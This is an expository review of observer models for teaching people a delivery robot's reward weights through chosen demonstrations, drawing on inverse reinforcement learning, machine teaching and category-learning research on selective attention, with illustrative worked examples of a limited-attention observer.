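# Observer models that attend to only a few reward features

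## Teaching people a robot's objective by showing examples

An observer model is a mathematical account of how a person's beliefs about a robot change after the person watches it act. Researchers in human–robot interaction use observer models to choose examples of a robot's behavior that will help people predict what it will do. Someone who works beside a delivery robot, or has to certify one, needs to know what it will do on terrain where nobody has watched it yet. People learn this if they spend long enough around a robot, but a short set of well-chosen examples may teach them sooner.

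Choosing good examples depends on what the viewer learns from each one. Standard observer models assume the viewer knows every quantity that affects the robot's decisions and weighs all of them every time. Other models assume the viewer tracks only some of those quantities, or learns from an example only when something visibly changes. The two kinds of model share most of their mathematics, and the standard ones are easier to start with.

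### The delivery robot and its reward

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a robot that carries a package across a grid of squares. Some squares hold mud, some hold a recharging station, and every action counts as a step. A person watches the robot make a few deliveries on different maps and then predicts its path on a new map.

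Three measurable aspects of a path decide how good it is for this robot: mud crossed, recharging and steps taken. These are its reward features. Each feature has a weight, the amount that one unit of it adds to or subtracts from the reward. The reward of a whole path is the weighted sum

R = w·φ = w_mud × (mud patches crossed) + w_recharge × (recharges) + w_step × (steps taken)

Here φ is the list of feature amounts, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add". The robot takes the path with the highest R. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the weights are in the ratio −3 to 3.5 to −1, so one patch of mud lowers R as much as three steps do.

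This function is the robot's objective. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same linear form for the objective of a human expert whose task a machine had to learn, and research on robots that teach people still uses it. The linear form restricts the designer less than it seems to, because a feature can be any function of the situation.

A person can predict what a robot will do from a feel for its trade-offs, such as how far it will go to stay out of mud, without knowing its weights. If the robot displayed the weights on a screen, the person would have to work out the best path from three numbers on every new map. This gets harder as the features multiply or become vague, like "aggressiveness" for a car.

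### From a detour to an inequality

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward that would make observed behavior the best choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem with machines as the learners. In robot teaching, the robot demonstrates and a person infers the reward from what it shows.

Suppose the straight route to the destination crosses one patch of mud, and the robot goes around it at a cost of two extra steps. Neither route passes a recharging station. If the robot always takes the best path, the detour must be worth at least as much as the straight route. Subtract the straight route's features from the detour's: one fewer mud patch, no difference in recharging, two more steps. The weighted sum of those differences cannot be negative:

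−1 × w_mud + 0 × w_recharge + 2 × w_step ≥ 0, or w_mud ≤ 2w_step

Both weights are negative, so the inequality means that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for a step. The observer needs some reason to think that steps are penalized at all. Lee and colleagues get this either from the fact that the robot wasted no steps or from an assumption that people expect efficiency anyway. The zero in the middle means that this example contains no information about recharging.

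One detour gives only a lower limit on the penalty for mud, so as far as the observer knows, the robot would take a detour of any length to avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore follow it with a map on which such an observer would expect a four-step detour, but the robot drives straight through the mud. If the straight route enters mud once, the same subtraction gives w_mud ≥ 4w_step, which means the penalty for mud is at most that of four steps. After two short videos, the observer can place the penalty between two and four steps, a range that contains the true value of three.

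However many videos a person watches, they can infer only the proportions of the robot's reward weights, because multiplying every weight by ten would not change its behavior. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which also rules out a robot with all weights at zero, for which any behavior would be optimal. The candidate weight vectors then lie on the surface of a sphere, and each inequality removes part of that surface.

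Every inequality also depends on a comparison path, the alternative that the observer compares with the path shown. Standard inverse reinforcement learning generates comparison paths by changing one action in the robot's path and then continuing as well as possible. Lee and colleagues object that people do not think like this. Some of the resulting paths avoid mud early on and go through it later, which no setting of the weights would produce. They instead sample weights that the observer might currently believe and use the best path under each. With 212 participants, examples chosen this way raised the share of correct predictions on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. The choice of comparison path clearly affects people's predictions, though it is hard to call the result an overall improvement.

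### Bayes' rule and its all-or-nothing case

The inequalities say which weights remain possible. A fuller observer model also says how probable each candidate is. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, use Bayes' rule for this:

P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) × P(path 1 | w) × P(path 2 | w) × …

P(w) is the probability the observer gave the weights w before seeing any examples. P(path | w) is the probability the observer would give the shown path if w were the robot's true weights. The terms can be multiplied because the examples are independent of one another once the weights are fixed. The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to one. Full Bayesian updating applies this rule to every candidate, using all features of every example.

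Exact inference is the special case in which P(path | w) is 1 if no other path on that map would earn more reward under w, and 0 otherwise. Each example therefore either rules out a candidate w permanently or leaves it unchanged.

A small calculation, made up here for illustration, shows the difference. Suppose the observer thinks the penalty for crossing mud is equally likely to be one, three or five steps. The two-step detour is evidence against a penalty of one, and the drive-through is evidence against a penalty of five. A mismatch between an example and a penalty has probability 0 under exact inference and 0.2 in the softer version.

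| Mud costs | At the start | Exact, after the detour | Exact, after both examples | Softer, after both examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 33% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 3 steps | 33% | 50% | 100% | 71% |
| 5 steps | 33% | 50% | 0% | 14% |

The exact learner has nothing left to learn after two examples, so repeating them doesn't help it. The softer learner is still unsure, and seeing the same two examples again raises its confidence in the right answer from 71% to 93%.

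Two problems with exact inference favor a softer rule for people. Huang and colleagues point out that a person cannot reliably tell a perfect path from a very slightly worse one, so it makes little sense to model the person as discarding candidates on that basis. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, address the other problem, which is that people sometimes fail a test on something they have learned according to the model, and exact inference has no good way to reverse that conclusion. Their model treats all weights on the right side of an inequality as equally good and makes those on the wrong side exponentially less likely the further they are from the boundary.

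### The teaching problem

Given an observer model, the teacher's task is easy to state. Write w* for the robot's true weights. Out of all available maps, choose the few for which

P(w* | the robot's best paths on those maps)

is as high as possible. The teacher chooses only the maps. The path on each one is whatever the robot would really do there, so the examples are selective but never staged. Selection of this kind also comes naturally to people. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, found in two experiments that people act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are merely doing it, and that even standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learn better from the teaching version.

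Infinitely many rewards explain any optimal behavior, so Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner recover any weights that lead to equally good behavior, rather than w* itself. They look for the smallest set of examples that rules out all other weights.

Checking every possible set of examples is infeasible because the number of sets doubles with each new candidate example. In practice, teachers choose greedily, starting with the single most useful example and repeatedly adding the one that contributes most to those already chosen. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) measure an example's usefulness by how much of the space of possible weights it eliminates. They show that, for a robot whose choices involve no randomness, the greedy method achieves at least 63% of what the best set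 would. Brown and Niekum instead list the inequalities that separate good weights from bad ones, discard any redundant inequalities, and pick examples until every remaining inequality is covered.

### Why one or two examples can be enough

Machine teaching is the general theory of choosing data for a known learner. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) give the example of a learner who must find a cut-off between 0 and 1. To locate it within 0.001, the learner needs about 1,000 randomly drawn examples, or about ten if it can choose its own questions. A teacher who already knows the answer needs only two, one just below the cut-off and one just above. For greater precision, the teacher can place the same two examples closer together.

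The two mud examples work in the same way, one from each side. Cakmak and Lopes needed only one example in two of their four navigation tasks, where a learner given randomly chosen examples needed on average about 16 times as many to do as well. In one of these tasks, dark ground took ten times as much energy to cross as light ground. Their algorithm chose a path starting at the square where the long route over light ground and the short route over dark ground took almost the same energy. The robot's choice there narrows down the weights a great deal, whereas from most other squares it would have gone the same way under a wide range of weights. Using exact inference, Huang and colleagues also arrived at a single example in their study of a simulated self-driving car.

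These low numbers come from small problems. On grids with eight features, Brown and Niekum's method needed about 17 single actions on average to teach an ideal learner. Cakmak and Lopes's method stopped after five to eight, and its learner then chose the wrong action in roughly a fifth to a third of the squares.

The more serious limit is that people are not ideal learners. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) showed some participants the two or three examples per task that Brown and Niekum's method selects, and showed others the same number of less informative examples. Participants predicted correctly 61% of the time after seeing the selected examples, 65% after moderately informative ones and 67% after the least informative. With 54 people in total, these differences were not statistically significant, but they show no sign of the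 predicted advantage. People also tended to rate the most informative examples as the least informative.

A failure like this should be expected when the teacher has the wrong model of the learner, because how informative an example is depends on the learner. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin. A learner that fits lines in the ordinary way can learn the slope perfectly from one point on the line. A learner that shrinks its estimates toward zero will learn the wrong slope from the same point, so the teacher has to shift the point to compensate.

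### The assumption of full attention

The soft version of Bayes' rule relaxes the standard model's assumption about how precisely people compare paths, but it keeps another assumption that might be wrong, that people know which features are relevant to the task. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and in a footnote they leave to future work how robot and person might agree on which features matter. In all three of their papers, Lee and colleagues assume a person who is aware of everything except the weights. To meet this assumption in their 2021 and 2022 studies, they told participants what the reward features were before the examples began.

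The formulas also assume that the person uses all the features in every example, but someone who has been told that the number of steps matters may still not count them. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, are unusual in dropping the assumption of shared features and allowing a learner who observes only a subset. They proved theorems and ran simulations with machine learners, but did not test the model on people.

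*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), which used a similar robot with mud and recharging stations, provides the most direct evidence on how people reason in these tasks. Of 25 participants who had to explain their answers, 15 wrote mostly about the costs of features and the trade-offs between them, as inverse reinforcement learning would suggest. This supports the view that people reason about rewards, but it doesn't show whether they kept track of every feature, since a person can discuss trade-offs while overlooking one of the features involved.

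An observer who sees the robot detour around the mud but ignores the length of the route leaves steps out of the inequality and learns only that w_mud ≤ 0. This means that mud is no advantage, but it might be only slightly bad or very bad. A teacher using the standard model would assume the same observer had learned that mud is at least as bad as two steps, and would choose the next example on that basis.

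## What category-learning experiments show about attention to features

A teacher who wants to allow for observers like this one must decide which features people are likely to track. The robot-teaching studies are little help here, because they assumed that people attend to every feature. Psychologists have studied a closely related question since the 1960s with a simpler task called category learning. A participant sees an object, guesses which group it belongs to, learns the right answer and moves on to the next object. The objects differ in several features, but often only some of these predict the group, so the experimenter can see whether people learn to ignore the rest.

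### Six ways to divide eight figures

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1961. Their task uses eight figures that differ in three features, which psychologists usually call dimensions. Each feature has two possible values, such as square or triangle for shape, black or white for color, and large or small for size. Four figures belong to one group and four to the other. There are six kinds of division, known as Types I to VI, if we ignore which feature plays which part.

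Type I depends on a single feature, such as shape, with squares in one group and triangles in the other. Type II depends on two features. For example, black squares and white triangles might form one group and white squares and black triangles the other, while size is irrelevant. The other four types depend on all three features. In Types III, IV and V, a rule about one feature works for six of the eight figures, and the other two are exceptions. In Type VI, changing any one feature moves a figure to the other group, so stating the rule is hardly shorter than listing the group each figure belongs to.

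The original study had only six participants. *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated it with 120 students, each of whom learned two of the six types. A student finished a problem after at least 32 correct answers in a row, or after 400 attempts.

| Type | Features needed | Figures that the best one-feature rule gets right | Average trials to finish |
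| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 1 | 8 of 8 | 44 |
| II | 2 | 4 of 8 | 85 |
| III | 3 | 6 of 8 | 122 |
| IV | 3 | 6 of 8 | 127 |
| V | 3 | 6 of 8 | 134 |
| VI | 3 | 4 of 8 | more than 190 |

Problems take longer to learn when more features matter, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Type VI is much harder than Types III to V and needs the same number. The Type II result is the most informative. Each of its features is useless alone, whereas in Types III to V a single feature gives the right answer three times out of four. People still found Type II easier than those three, although several theories of learning predicted the opposite, and someone who simply expected similar figures to belong together would find it harder. People can't safely ignore any feature in Types III to V, but Shepard and his coauthors suggested that in Type II they learn to ignore the irrelevant one, which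 leaves only four combinations to remember.

### One attention weight for each feature

Nosofsky's generalized context model, published in 1986, turns this explanation into arithmetic. It assumes that people remember the examples they have seen, along with the group each belonged to, and classify a new object by its similarity to those memories. The similarity between a new object x and a remembered object y is

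s(x, y) = exp(−c × (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃))

Each d is the difference between the two objects on one feature. For features with only two values, *Gaze Insights into Partially-Encoded Representations of Objects and Categories* (Vance, Darby and Weichart, 2025) sets d to 0 if the objects match and 1 if they don't. Each a is an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1, so attending more to one feature means attending less to the others. The constant c controls how quickly similarity falls as differences accumulate. The probability that a person puts x in group A is the total similarity of x to the remembered members of A, divided by its total similarity to everything remembered.

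A small made-up case shows what the attention weights do. Suppose a person remembers two figures, a large black square from group A and a small white triangle from group B, and now sees a small black triangle. The new figure matches the one from A only in color, and matches the one from B in shape and size. With c = 3, the model gives these answers:

| Attention to color, shape and size | Similarity to the A figure | Similarity to the B figure | Probability of answering A |
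| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 86% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 95% |

The memories and the new figure are the same in every row, but the answer changes from probably B to almost certainly A. In the last row, shape and size have no effect, so the person treats the small black triangle and the large black square as identical. A zero weight is the simplest way to represent a feature outside someone's attention set, the list of features they track.

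Attention weights are easy to confuse with the weights in a robot's reward, such as the −3 on mud, which specifies how bad mud is for the robot. An attention weight is never negative, and it measures only how much a difference in a feature influences the observer's judgment.

### Learning what to attend to

In the generalized context model, researchers usually choose the attention weights that best fit a person's answers after the experiment. The model does not explain how the person arrived at them. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, added a learning rule. His model is a small neural network that stores every training figure, learns how strongly each one is associated with each group, and adjusts its attention weights whenever its output differs from the correct answer. It makes each adjustment in the direction that would have reduced the error, a method called gradient descent. With the similarity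 formula above, the adjustment works out as

change in aᵢ = −λ × c × Σⱼ (eⱼ × sⱼ × dᵢⱼ)

where λ is the learning rate, sⱼ is the similarity of the current figure to stored figure j, and dᵢⱼ is how much those two figures differ on feature i. The term eⱼ is positive if figure j pulls the model toward the right answer and negative if it pulls toward the wrong one.

In the example, suppose the small black triangle really belongs to A. With equal attention, the model leans toward B because the triangle resembles the small white one. Those two figures differ only in color, so attention to color increases. The large black square pushes the model toward A, the correct group, but is too dissimilar to have much influence. It differs from the new figure in shape and size, so attention to both decreases. This single mistake moves the model from the first row of the table toward the second. Very early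 in training, though, the stored figures are only weakly associated with the groups, so they have little influence in either direction and attention hardly changes.

Nosofsky and colleagues fitted four models to their students' learning curves, and ALCOVE fit best overall. They concluded that models based on similarity or on learned associations need some form of selective attention to match what people do.

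SUSTAIN, a later model by Love, Medin and Gureckis (2004), also gives more attention to features that turn out to be useful, but it stores much less than ALCOVE, which keeps a separate trace of each example. SUSTAIN begins with one cluster for everything it has seen and adds another only after a surprise, such as finding out that a bat is a mammal after predicting that it was a bird. It blends examples that fit its predictions into existing clusters, so later examples can refine the new one. If people learn about robots this way, a drive through the mud after several detours may affect them more than another detour would, although Love and colleagues developed the model for categories, not robot behavior.

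### When people's gaze narrows

Speed of learning is only indirect evidence about attention. Rehder and Hoffman (2003), in *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning*, recorded where 72 students looked while they learned Type I, II, IV or VI. Each student saw three symbols instead of a geometric figure. The symbols were at the corners of a large triangle, far enough apart for the eye tracker to show which one the student was looking at. One corner might contain a dollar or cent sign, and another a plus or minus sign.

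By the end of training, students who had learned Type I were looking at about one symbol per trial, those who had learned Type II at about two, and those who had learned Type IV or VI at all three. Only one of the 18 students who learned Type I and two of the 18 who learned Type II were still looking at symbols that did not help. This is strong evidence that people stop looking at features they do not need.

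The timing fits the models less well. Averaged over students, gaze seemed to narrow gradually, as ALCOVE predicts, but few individual students behaved like the average. Fifteen of the 18 students in the Type I condition typically looked at two or three symbols per trial at first and answered no better than chance. Then, within a few trials, they stopped making mistakes and looked only at the symbol that mattered. One student looked at all three symbols on most of the first 21 trials and at a single symbol on every trial after that. Of the remaining three students, one looked at one symbol throughout, one narrowed gradually, and one looked at all three to the end and had probably memorized the answers. Across the whole Type I group, errors stopped at around trial 15 on average, and gaze narrowed one or two trials later.

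The results also fit poorly with theories in which people begin by testing a rule about one feature and add others if it fails, since these students began by looking at nearly everything. The gaze evidence is not conclusive, because someone can look at three symbols while thinking about only one. Rehder and Hoffman think this is unlikely, because people who look so efficiently later would not waste so much effort at the start.

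*Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization* (McColeman, Barnes and colleagues, 2014) measured how much the share of viewing time given to each feature changed from one trial to the next, in nine experiments with eye tracking and one with mouse movements. In most of them, the size of the change had little to do with errors. If errors drove shifts in attention, as they do in ALCOVE, gaze should have shifted more after wrong answers than after right ones. Attention weights cannot be observed, so ALCOVE might still describe an internal process that gaze does not follow closely, but it is not a good guide to when people will look away from a feature.

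### Looking after the answer appears

Most of this research is about what people look at before they answer. Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021), in *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, reanalyzed six eye-tracking experiments with 505 participants to see what people look at afterwards, when the object and the correct answer are both on the screen. Looking at feedback is closer to watching a robot, where the observer studies a situation and its outcome together.

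In all six experiments, people spent more time on the useful features than on the useless ones, even when only one of the three features was useful. They spent less than half of their viewing time on the answer. After a mistake, they looked for longer, mainly at the object's features. As they learned, they increasingly skipped the answer stage without looking at anything, most often in the easier tasks. Models such as ALCOVE assume that the learner takes in every feature of every example, but these results suggest that people do so less as training goes on.

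Attention can also keep shifting without errors or feedback. Dolguikh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Blair, Watson and Meier in which feedback ended once a participant had given 24 correct answers in a row. Participants' gaze continued to move away from irrelevant features after that, even though they had no mistakes to correct.

Two of the six experiments, with 291 participants in total, used invented microorganisms with three visible parts. The form of one part determined which of the other two mattered, so the useful feature changed from item to item. People found this hard to learn, but in the larger experiment most of them came to look at different parts for different groups. Blair, Watson and colleagues (*Extremely Selective Attention*, 2009) had already found in two eye-tracking studies that people can quickly learn to do this, and that their gaze moves within a trial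 according to what they have just seen.

The same kind of problem arises with a delivery robot. Recharging does not affect its route when no station is within reach, and mud does not affect it when the shortest route is dry. An observer could reasonably attend to recharging on one map and ignore it on the next. A model with one fixed attention weight per feature cannot represent this, so a teacher may need a model whose weights depend on the map.

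### Features that people never take in

A low attention weight on a feature in the generalized context model may mean that people remember the feature but don't use it when they decide, or that they never took it in. The difference matters to a teacher because a later hint can bring the feature back only if people remember it.

Vance and colleagues tested this with 120 participants and drawings of amoeba-like organisms with five small parts. One part always indicated the species, and each of the other four usually did. After 120 training trials with feedback, participants saw new organisms in which the fully reliable part pointed to one species and most of the other parts pointed to the other. 74 participants gave answers that fitted a model that concentrates on the reliable part, and 28 gave answers that fitted a model that weighs all five parts equally. The remaining 18 seemed to be guessing.

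In a separate test, participants had to say which parts they had seen before. Those who had concentrated on the reliable part were about 15 percentage points worse at recognizing the other parts than the reliable one. Those who had spread their attention showed no such difference. The researchers then replaced the model's attention weights with each person's viewing times. The versions that best explained people's answers assumed that parts a person had barely looked at during training were also largely missing from their memory.

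By the same reasoning, a person who paid no attention to route length in the first two robot videos may be unable to reinterpret them after learning that the number of steps matters. The experiment also shows how much attention can vary among people with the same training. When several features would each work, a teacher should not expect everyone to use the same one or ignore the same ones.

How people explore can also make such gaps permanent. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* (Braunlich and Love, 2021) presents a model of a learner who looks at one feature at a time and stops when another look is unlikely to be worthwhile. Such a learner may find one feature that works well enough, stop checking the others, and keep false beliefs about them indefinitely. The model includes an optional bonus for looking at neglected features, which reduces this risk.

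### When one feature in three pays

Yael Niv, Yuan Chang Leong and their colleagues have studied attention in tasks where people learn which features bring a reward. These tasks are closer to a robot's objective, which is about reward, than sorting tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Reward-sensitive attention dynamics during human reinforcement learning*, Radulescu, Leong and Niv asked 25 people to choose repeatedly among three columns, each containing a face, a house and a tool. At any one time, only one of these three categories affected the chance of a reward. Participants had to discover which category mattered and which item in it was most likely to bring a reward.

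The researchers estimated each person's attention on every trial from eye movements and, separately, from brain scans. They then compared three accounts of how attention moves: it might follow whatever the person has chosen recently, whatever has recently been rewarded, or the value that the person has learned to assign to each face, house and tool. In the third account, the person expects a column to be worth the sum of its three values. After each choice, the values in the chosen column change according to

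new value = old value + η × (reward received − sum of the three values)

where η is a learning rate. Values of items outside the chosen column decay toward zero. The model then directs most attention to the feature that contains the highest-valued item.

This third account predicted eye movements best in 17 of the 25 participants. In the brain data, it was clearly better than the account based on choices but not reliably better than the one based on recent rewards. Whichever of those two is right, people attended to features that had led to reward. Earlier work by the group had shown that attention also affects what people learn from each reward.

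The sum of values has the same form as the robot's reward, so this model is a more natural starting point for robot teaching than one based on similarity. But participants in this task earned the rewards themselves, and at worst they received nothing. Two of the delivery robot's three features lower its reward, and that loss falls on the robot rather than the observer. The experiment provides no evidence that an observer would attend to what the robot is trying to avoid.

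### Training items for people who retrieve few memories

All of the studies so far describe learners. *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* is one of the few studies that used a model of human limits to choose teaching examples and then tested them on people. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) taught 600 online participants to sort horizontal lines into two groups by length, with a cut-off in the middle of the range.

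The researchers used the generalized context model with an extra exponent, γ. The model raises each group's total similarity to the power γ before comparing the two. A low γ represents a person who bases each decision on a few memories, retrieved partly at random, while a high γ represents someone who can draw on everything they have stored. The researchers took the low value, about 4.8, from an earlier experiment with people and made the high value ten times larger. They computed which 20 training lines would lead to the fewest errors under each version. The low-capacity learner had one best set, in which the lines for each group were bunched together far from the cut-off. Many sets were equally good for the high-capacity learner, including one bunched right beside the cut-off.

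| Training lines | Predicted error, low capacity | Predicted error, high capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bunched far from the cut-off | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly outward from the cut-off | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Bunched close to the cut-off | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Chosen at random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

No learner could get an error rate below 21.6%, because the correct answers in the test were partly random. People's results followed the low-capacity predictions more closely. They did best with the far and evenly spread lines, less well with random lines, and worst with lines close to the cut-off. 97% of participants could tell which of the two lines nearest the cut-off was longer, so poor eyesight was not the reason. The evidence for the low-capacity model comes mainly from the poor results with the close lines. The far lines, which were best according to the model, did not lead to significantly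 better results than the evenly spread ones.

The close lines worked worst for these participants, even though an ideal learner learns fastest from examples of that kind. Close calls for the robot, such as a detour that is only just worthwhile, resemble these lines. This may partly explain why the most informative examples did not help people in the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues.

Patil and colleagues, however, modelled limited memory, not limited attention to features. The lines differed only in length, so there was no second feature to overlook, and the researchers left objects with several features to future work. Their study is good evidence that a teacher benefits from modelling people's actual limits, but it does not test limited attention. When people learn less from a robot's examples than full Bayesian updating predicts, poor memory could therefore be the reason instead of limited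 attention.

### From figures on a screen to a robot's path

The finding most likely to carry over is that people stop attending to features they do not need for the task, and which features they need depends on the examples. If viewers can predict every map in a lesson from the mud alone, they have no reason to follow anything else, and many will probably ignore the steps. The teacher's choice of examples therefore affects which features people track, as well as what they learn about them.

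This kind of inattention takes time to develop. Even for a Type I problem, students needed about a dozen trials to find the one feature that mattered, and in the eye-tracking version most of them looked at nearly every feature until then. Robot lessons often consist of two or three examples, so viewers who miss the step count probably never noticed it, rather than having learned to ignore it. The sorting experiments provide less evidence about why people fail to notice a feature.

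Step count is easy to miss because it is not in any one place. In an eye-tracking study, each symbol stays in its own corner of the screen and can be read at a glance. Mud is visible as soon as the map appears, but to know the length of the route, a person has to count squares as the robot moves. To know whether the route was a detour, they must also imagine the route the robot did not take. An eye tracker could show that someone watched the robot all the way to its destination, but not whether they counted.

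The robot also adds up features along a path and trades them off against one another. Suppose we plot each map by how many mud patches a detour avoids and how many extra steps it takes. A diagonal line then separates the maps where the robot takes the detour from those where it drives through the mud. Attention weights can stretch or shrink either axis of this plot but cannot rotate it. Kruschke counts this limit in his model's favor, because people also tend to take longer to learn groups that a diagonal line separates. Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018) likewise note in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning* that people learn rules more easily when they can attend to a few features and ignore the rest than when they must combine them all. The robot's trade-offs are harder to learn because they combine features, and someone who finds them too hard may fall back on a simple rule such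 as "it avoids mud".

The largest difference is that people watching a robot get no feedback. In all of these experiments, people made a choice during training and then found out whether it was right or earned a reward. Someone watching a robot sees what it did but has made no guess that its path could confirm or contradict, so a model like ALCOVE would have no error to learn from. Dolguikh and colleagues cite a study by Ashby and others in which participants sorted without feedback and tended to use single-feature rules, even when the task required two features. If people treat robot paths in the same way, those who only watch will rely on fewer features than those who predict each path before they see it. None of these studies made that comparison.

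## Modelling an observer who tracks only some reward features

To model an observer who tracks only some reward features, the probability of the path shown in Bayes' rule must depend only on the features that person uses. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the closest published rule, but there the learner is a robot. The robot shows a person two ways of carrying a coffee mug past a laptop, asks which is better, and infers from the answer what the person cares about. The same formula can describe a person who sees a robot take one route instead of another, but the robot-teaching studies have not tested it for that use.

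### A likelihood that uses only the attention set

Write S for the attention set. For each feature i, let Δφᵢ be the amount on the path shown minus the amount on the comparison path. A limited-attention observer takes the weighted sum of these differences over the features in S only:

advantage(w, S) = sum of wᵢ × Δφᵢ over the features i in S

Under exact inference, the observer keeps a candidate w if this advantage is zero or more. A softer rule turns the advantage into a probability:

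P(path | w, S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × advantage(w, S)))

The number β measures how reliably the observer expects the robot to take the better route. With β = 1, an advantage of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and an advantage of 0 gives 50%. Merker and colleagues use this formula with a separate β for each feature. Setting one β to zero means the person chooses "as if that feature did not exist".

These probabilities go into Bayes' rule as before, which gives the observer's belief P(w | examples, S).

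The observer reads an example correctly if the two routes have equal amounts of every ignored feature, because the sum is then complete. If the routes have equal amounts of every tracked feature, the advantage is zero for every w and the observer learns nothing from the example. Examples are risky when tracked and ignored features both differ, because the observer then uses the tracked features to explain a choice that partly depended on the ignored ones.

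### Six examples for three observers

The following example shows how this happens, using the delivery robot with made-up numbers and observers. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The observer knows this, but does not know the penalty for a mud patch, m, which could be 1, 3 or 5, or the value of a recharge, r, which could be 1.5, 3.5 or 5.5. The observer initially considers all nine combinations equally likely, and the true values are m = 3 and r = 3.5. In each of the examples A to F, the robot chooses between two routes, and the last three columns show what each observer infers from its choice.

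| Example | What the robot does | Full attention | Tracks mud and steps | Tracks recharging and steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Takes 2 extra steps to avoid one mud patch | m ≥ 2 | m ≥ 2 | No value fits |
| B | Crosses one mud patch rather than take 4 extra steps | m ≤ 4 | m ≤ 4 | Nothing |
| C | Takes 2 extra steps to recharge | r ≥ 2 | No value fits | r ≥ 2 |
| D | Declines 4 extra steps to recharge | r ≤ 4 | Nothing | r ≤ 4 |
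| E | Takes a route with two mud patches and a recharge over a clean route 4 steps longer | 2m ≤ r + 4 | m ≤ 2 | Nothing |
| F | Takes the clean route when it is only 2 steps longer | 2m ≥ r + 2 | m ≥ 1 | No value fits |

A teacher who assumes full attention would choose E and F. E reduces the nine candidates to five, whereas A, B, C or D alone would leave six. Adding F leaves only the true pair. Without E and F, the teacher would need all four of the other examples to identify that pair.

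An observer who tracks only mud and steps thinks the robot in E drives through two mud patches to save four steps. Two patches would then be no worse than four steps, so m must be 1. F does not correct this, because its two routes look equally good when m = 1. The observer therefore finishes the lesson wrongly certain that m is 1.

The mistake is easier to see if m can take any value. Someone who already knew that a recharge is worth 3.5 would conclude from E and F that m lies between 2.75 and 3.75. The mud-tracker concludes that it lies between 1 and 2. Both ranges have a width of 1, but the mud-tracker's is lower by 1.75, half the value of a recharge.

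An observer who tracks only recharging and steps can explain E, because the robot saves steps and also recharges. In F, however, the robot gives up a recharge and walks two extra steps. No positive value of r explains that choice, so this observer has no candidate left.

The softer rule avoids this dead end, but it does not lead to the right answer. These are the beliefs after E and F with β = 1:

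| Observer | Exact inference | Softer rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | m = 3, r = 3.5 | 62% on m = 3, and 30% on the true pair |
| Tracks mud and steps | m = 1 | 79% on m = 1, 21% on m = 3 |
| Tracks recharging and steps | No candidate | 86% on r = 1.5 |

The recharge-tracker settles on r = 1.5 because that value is the best available explanation, even though it gives the robot's choice in F a probability of only 3%.

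The mud-tracker would have learned that m = 3 from examples A and B, since neither route passes a station. The recharge-tracker would likewise learn r from C and D. C would only confuse a mud-tracker, who sees two wasted steps. The visible-change rule is one way to handle that.

### Zero in the explanation, undecided in belief

The mud-tracker explains E as if a recharge were worth nothing. But r does not appear in their likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their belief about r at the prior, with a probability of one third on each value. They have not considered recharging at all, so they have not concluded that the robot doesn't care about it.

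An earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), describes the same ambiguity for robots that learn from human demonstrations. If a person carries a mug past a laptop at varying distances, the robot cannot tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or busy keeping the mug upright. Any weight on that distance fits equally well. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot therefore holds a flat belief over the weight of a feature that the person taught poorly, but is fairly confident that the weight of a feature irrelevant to the task is near zero.

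A model of a human observer needs this distinction because the two beliefs lead to different predictions once the person starts paying attention to stations. Suppose a test map has no mud and a station three steps out of the way. The real robot would go there, since 3.5 is more than 3. A mud-tracker who still ignores stations predicts the direct route. If the same person notices the station during the test, they know only the prior over r, and two of its three values make the trip worthwhile, so they should expect the robot to recharge with 67% probability. Someone who really believes that r is zero would still predict the direct route after noticing the station.

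A teacher should specify separately which features a person tracks during the lesson and which they use in the test. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, a study of rats, makes a similar distinction by comparing models in which attention affects only choices, only learning, or both.

A reminder at test time cannot correct what the mud-tracker learned about mud. If someone tells them after E and F that a recharge is worth 3.5, they will still believe that m = 1, although the two values together contradict F. To correct that belief, they would have to remember the stations in the videos.

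### When the teacher does not know the attention set

A teacher will rarely know which features someone tracks. The natural solution is a mixture, which gives each possible set a probability P(S) and averages the resulting beliefs:

P(w | examples) = sum over S of P(S) × P(w | examples, S)

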